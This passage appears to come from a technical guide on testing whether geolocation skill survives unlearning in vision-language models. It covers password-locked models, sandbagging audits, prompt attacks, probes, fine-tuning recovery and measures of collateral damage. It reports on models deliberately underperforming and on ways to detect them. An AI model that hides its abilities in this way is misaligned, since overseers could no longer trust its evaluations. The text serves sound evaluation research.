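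### Hiding a skill to see which tests find it

When a test finds no sign of a skill, the result is informative only if the test would have detected the skill had it been there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check this. Language models were trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's performance with the password shows how much skill it has. Testers who don't know the password can then try to bring out the skill by other means, which researchers call elicitation.

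In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability. They mention shallow unlearning as one way a developer might cause sandbagging by mistake. One team prepared five models, two of which had password-locked skills, and another team tried to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

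Both studies used text tasks. Before testing an unlearned VLM, a developer could train a copy of the original model to geolocate only when given a password, then run every test on that copy without the password. If a test can't recover geolocation that is known to be present, its failure on the unlearned model is only weak evidence that the skill is gone.

### Questions and worked examples

Direct questions are the easiest test to run, so they should come first. Evaluators should show the model the same photo and ask separately for coordinates, a place name, a caption and advice on which phrasebook to pack. None of these prompts should contain the answer. Otherwise the test will measure obedience rather than geolocation skill, as some of VLM-UnBench's tests did.

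The next test is to reword the question. *Cascade* (2026) tests models that have unlearned facts about TOFU's invented authors with five kinds of question: the original, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a partial clue and an explicit demand for the information. Its summary figures average over all five, which could hide a single wording that recovers the facts. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), most rewordings barely changed the accuracy of one unlearned model, but one raised it by more than 20 points. Testers should therefore report the best wording as well as the average. They should choose the best wording on one set of photos and score it on another, because the best of many wordings will look good partly by luck.

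Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge too weak for the model to name a place unaided. The wrong options determine what the question tests. Choosing between Lima, Nairobi, Oslo and Osaka mostly requires knowledge of climate and building styles, while choosing between four districts of Lima requires local knowledge. The format of a question can also change the answer, so *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) puts each question in six formats, with "I don't know" as one of the options.

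Multiple-choice accuracy shouldn't be the only measure. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on hazardous biology. NPO and RMU both reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 27% or 28%, close to guessing. When the models wrote their own answers, 16% of the RMU model's answers still contained the correct information, compared with 2% of the NPO model's and 70% of the original model's. The NPO figure is low partly because the model often wrote gibberish.

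*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap in the other direction. It tested an attack that automatically searches for a string of text to revive unlearned knowledge. Accuracy was 53.9% when scored by the model's most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when scored by the text it wrote. A result that appears in only one format is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

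*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) puts five worked examples in the prompt to encourage the model to answer the next question. In *Prompt Attacks*, five examples didn't help with the unlearned models. For geolocation, the examples should come from different countries than the test photo, so that they demonstrate the task without teaching the model what the test photo's country looks like.

A prompt can contain enough information to raise a model's test score. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions. They optimised such a string on a model that had overfitted the biology test, then gave it to an ordinary model that had unlearned nothing. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. An unlearned model that improves when given an optimised prompt might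 likewise have learned from the prompt, so testers should give the same prompt to a model that never had the skill.

Prompting did poorly at detecting skills that were known to be hidden. Taylor and colleagues report that one of the two locked models gained less from the prompts than some models with no hidden skill. The team also tried irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, and never found a principled way to tell whether a gain indicated a hidden skill. If all the prompts fail on an unlearned VLM, the developer has some evidence about what ordinary users could recover, but very little about what remains in the weights.

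### Looking inside, and reasoning from a description

Probes can detect information that no prompt brings out. Taylor and colleagues' testers used probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive statements. The probes gave high readings for one of the locked models, but double negatives, which the other team had taught some models to use, caused false alarms. A location probe is easier to check because the testers know the true coordinates. Its score must still be compared with the score for a model that never learned geolocation, because that model's vectors will also contain some location information. Probes have so far recovered only coarse location, so a poor score can't show that the model can no longer find the right street.

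Researchers can change a model's activations instead of reading them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) did this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* and recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

Another test splits geolocation into two steps. The unlearned model first describes the photo in detail. Then, in a new conversation without the photo, it guesses the location from its own description. Testers give the same description to the original model. If only the original model can place the scene, the unlearned one has probably lost the link between the clues and the places. If both can, a user could get the location from the unlearned model by following the same two steps. The argument from description implies that a model that still describes scenes well will inevitably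 succeed sometimes.

Failure is harder to interpret, because models are bad at describing the decisive clue. Georgia Tech researchers describe how the champion Radu Casapu reads a rural scene. A white house with a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal, and what look like eucalyptus trees narrow it to Galicia or northern Portugal. He settles on Galicia because the signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. The researchers found that VLMs struggle to give explanations like this. A model might write "a road with signposts", leave out their shape, and still use that shape when it guesses from the photo.

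### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the strongest test on this list, and it works best on skills that researchers have hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a locked model's ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Coordinates are also a short answer, so demonstrations that explain the clues before giving the location might recover more of the skill per photo.

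They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. It often worked, but it could fail when none of those attempts was good enough to reward. Geolocation testers can avoid this problem because photos with known coordinates are easy to get.

Whether training recovers a hidden skill depends on the data used. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one of the locked models underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one task restored its skill on others. The other underperformed on a single computer-security task, and training it on different tasks didn't help. By analogy, measuring what geolocation skill remains in an unlearned VLM might require training it on geolocation itself, because training only on captions or plant names could miss that skill.

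Fan and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing whether unlearning survives further training on both related and unrelated material. Training on the forgotten material did more to undo unlearning overall, but methods ranked differently in the two tests. NPO withstood related training better than RMU did, though it could do worse after training on unrelated tasks. Compressing the model's weights is another test that takes little extra effort. In one test on books, compression to four bits raised NPO's score on the content it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3, but the same compression changed nothing on hazardous biology.

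Password-locked models may make fine-tuning look better at recovering hidden skills than it is, because their lock can be a simple rule that further training may easily switch off. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it through later fine-tuning. Unlearning may make a skill harder to recover than either kind of lock does, so a developer shouldn't stop after one demonstration.

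### How much of the gap returns

Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as recover suppressed ones. In the auditing contest, the password showed that the second locked model's performance on the security task was suppressed by 13 points, but training on one solved example raised its score by about 35 points. One of the models with no suppressed performance gained 10 points on a hard science exam after fine-tuning.

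Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem on TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of the invented authors. Its performance on held-out questions also improved significantly, although it had never been trained on the answers. Even invented data contains patterns that help a model guess, and photos of real streets contain far more of them.

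Testers therefore need a reference model as the control. The original, the control and the unlearned model should all get the same photos, the same number of training steps and the same choice of learning rates. Recovery is then

R = (relearned − control) / (original − control)

where each term is a model's score on new photos after that training, and "relearned" is the unlearned model's. R is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control, and 1 if it has caught up with the original. The original gets the training as well because fine-tuning can raise or lower its score for reasons that have nothing to do with unlearning.

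Take an invented case in which the original places 24% of new photos within 1 km, the control 6% and the relearned model 20%:

R = (20 − 6) / (24 − 6) = 14/18 ≈ 78%

Relearning has recovered more than three quarters of the gap, so most of the skill was only suppressed. Now suppose that within 200 km the original model scores 70%, the control 55% and the relearned model 58%. R is then 3/15, or 20%. In both cases the relearned model reaches 83% of the original's score, but at the coarser distance the control does nearly as well, so little of the relearned model's score can be due to leftover skill.

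R is noisy because it is a ratio of differences. With 300 independent photos for each model, the standard error of the 78% is about 17 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes around 3,000 photos per model. R becomes too unstable to use when the original and the control have similar scores.

Recovery after very little training is the most convincing evidence that a skill remained in the model. Feng and colleagues cite a result, similar to Dang and colleagues', in which training on five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. They suggest that evaluators set an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may put into the model. For geolocation, testers could report R after 10, 100 and 1,000 photos, which would also reveal a recovery that appears early and then fades.

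The control is difficult to get because even an approximate one, trained with place names hidden from its captions, needs its own training run. Testers without a control could use the constant-guess baseline instead. This makes R too high, since a real control would learn something from the photos, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the leftover skill.

### Damage, from near to far

Collateral damage needs as much care as the target skill. Dolgova and Stich found that it was worst close to the forget set, so the tests should start with the abilities that geolocation uses most and work outwards. This order is a reasonable guess:

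| Ability | Example of a question | What it shares with geolocation |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | What is this tower called? | Recognising particular places |
| Plants | Which tree is flowering by the kerb? | Clues to climate and latitude |
| Architecture | What are these roofs made of? | Regional building styles |
| Languages on signs | What language is this, and what does it say? | Clues to country and street |
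| Map reading | Which station is nearest the river? | Place names and layout |
| Scene description | What is happening in this street? | Most visible detail |
| General visual tests | What does this chart show? | Basic vision |
| General text tests | Solve this maths problem. | The language part of the model |

Testers should test plants, architecture, signs and descriptions on the same street photos they use for geolocation, since a model may recognise a jacaranda in a close-up from a gardening book but not one behind a parked car. Whoever orders the unlearning has to say beforehand whether the model should still name landmarks, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a drop in the first row is damage or success.

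GeoGuesser Bench already includes some questions about streets that don't ask for the location, such as reading a shop's name or counting objects. Across its 23 models, skill at these was only weakly related to skill at geolocation. GPT-5.4 ranked third at locating the researchers' own scenes but tied for 18th at finding objects. But the agents had to move around to find the objects, and they often failed because they navigated badly. Fixed photos would remove the need to navigate, so they would better test what an unlearned model can still see.

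A general benchmark can miss a severe loss in an ability close to the one removed. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about plants and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%, the model gets ten more questions wrong and its overall score drops by one point. That is less than the benchmark's standard error, which is about 1.4 points for a model that scores around 75%. Scoring the 20 plant questions separately is too imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points, so each nearby ability needs several hundred questions of its own.

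The order in the table could also be wrong for a particular model. Dolgova and Stich measured closeness from the model's internal vectors, and testers could do the same, grouping the questions by how similar their photos are to those in the forget set. If the losses rise steadily with similarity, the damage is spreading from the target, and the developer knows where to look for more. Testers should compare each group's scores with the control's as well as the original's to see how much of the loss comes from the unlearning method, because a model that never learned what places look like might also be a little worse at architecture.

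The model should write its own answers in these tests, too. Fan and colleagues found that NPO looked about as harmless as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability but did much more damage to performance on maths problems and instructions that required written answers. A VLM could likewise pick "jacaranda" from four options but be unable to write a usable sentence about the street.

Combining the results into one figure brings back the problem with averages, although some averages are worse than others. Suppose a model keeps all of its performance on seven of the eight abilities but only 20% on plants. The ordinary mean is 90%. The harmonic mean, which Fan and colleagues use to combine their tests, is 67%, because it gives more weight to low values. Neither figure shows that the loss is in plants, so a developer should publish all eight results and highlight the worst.
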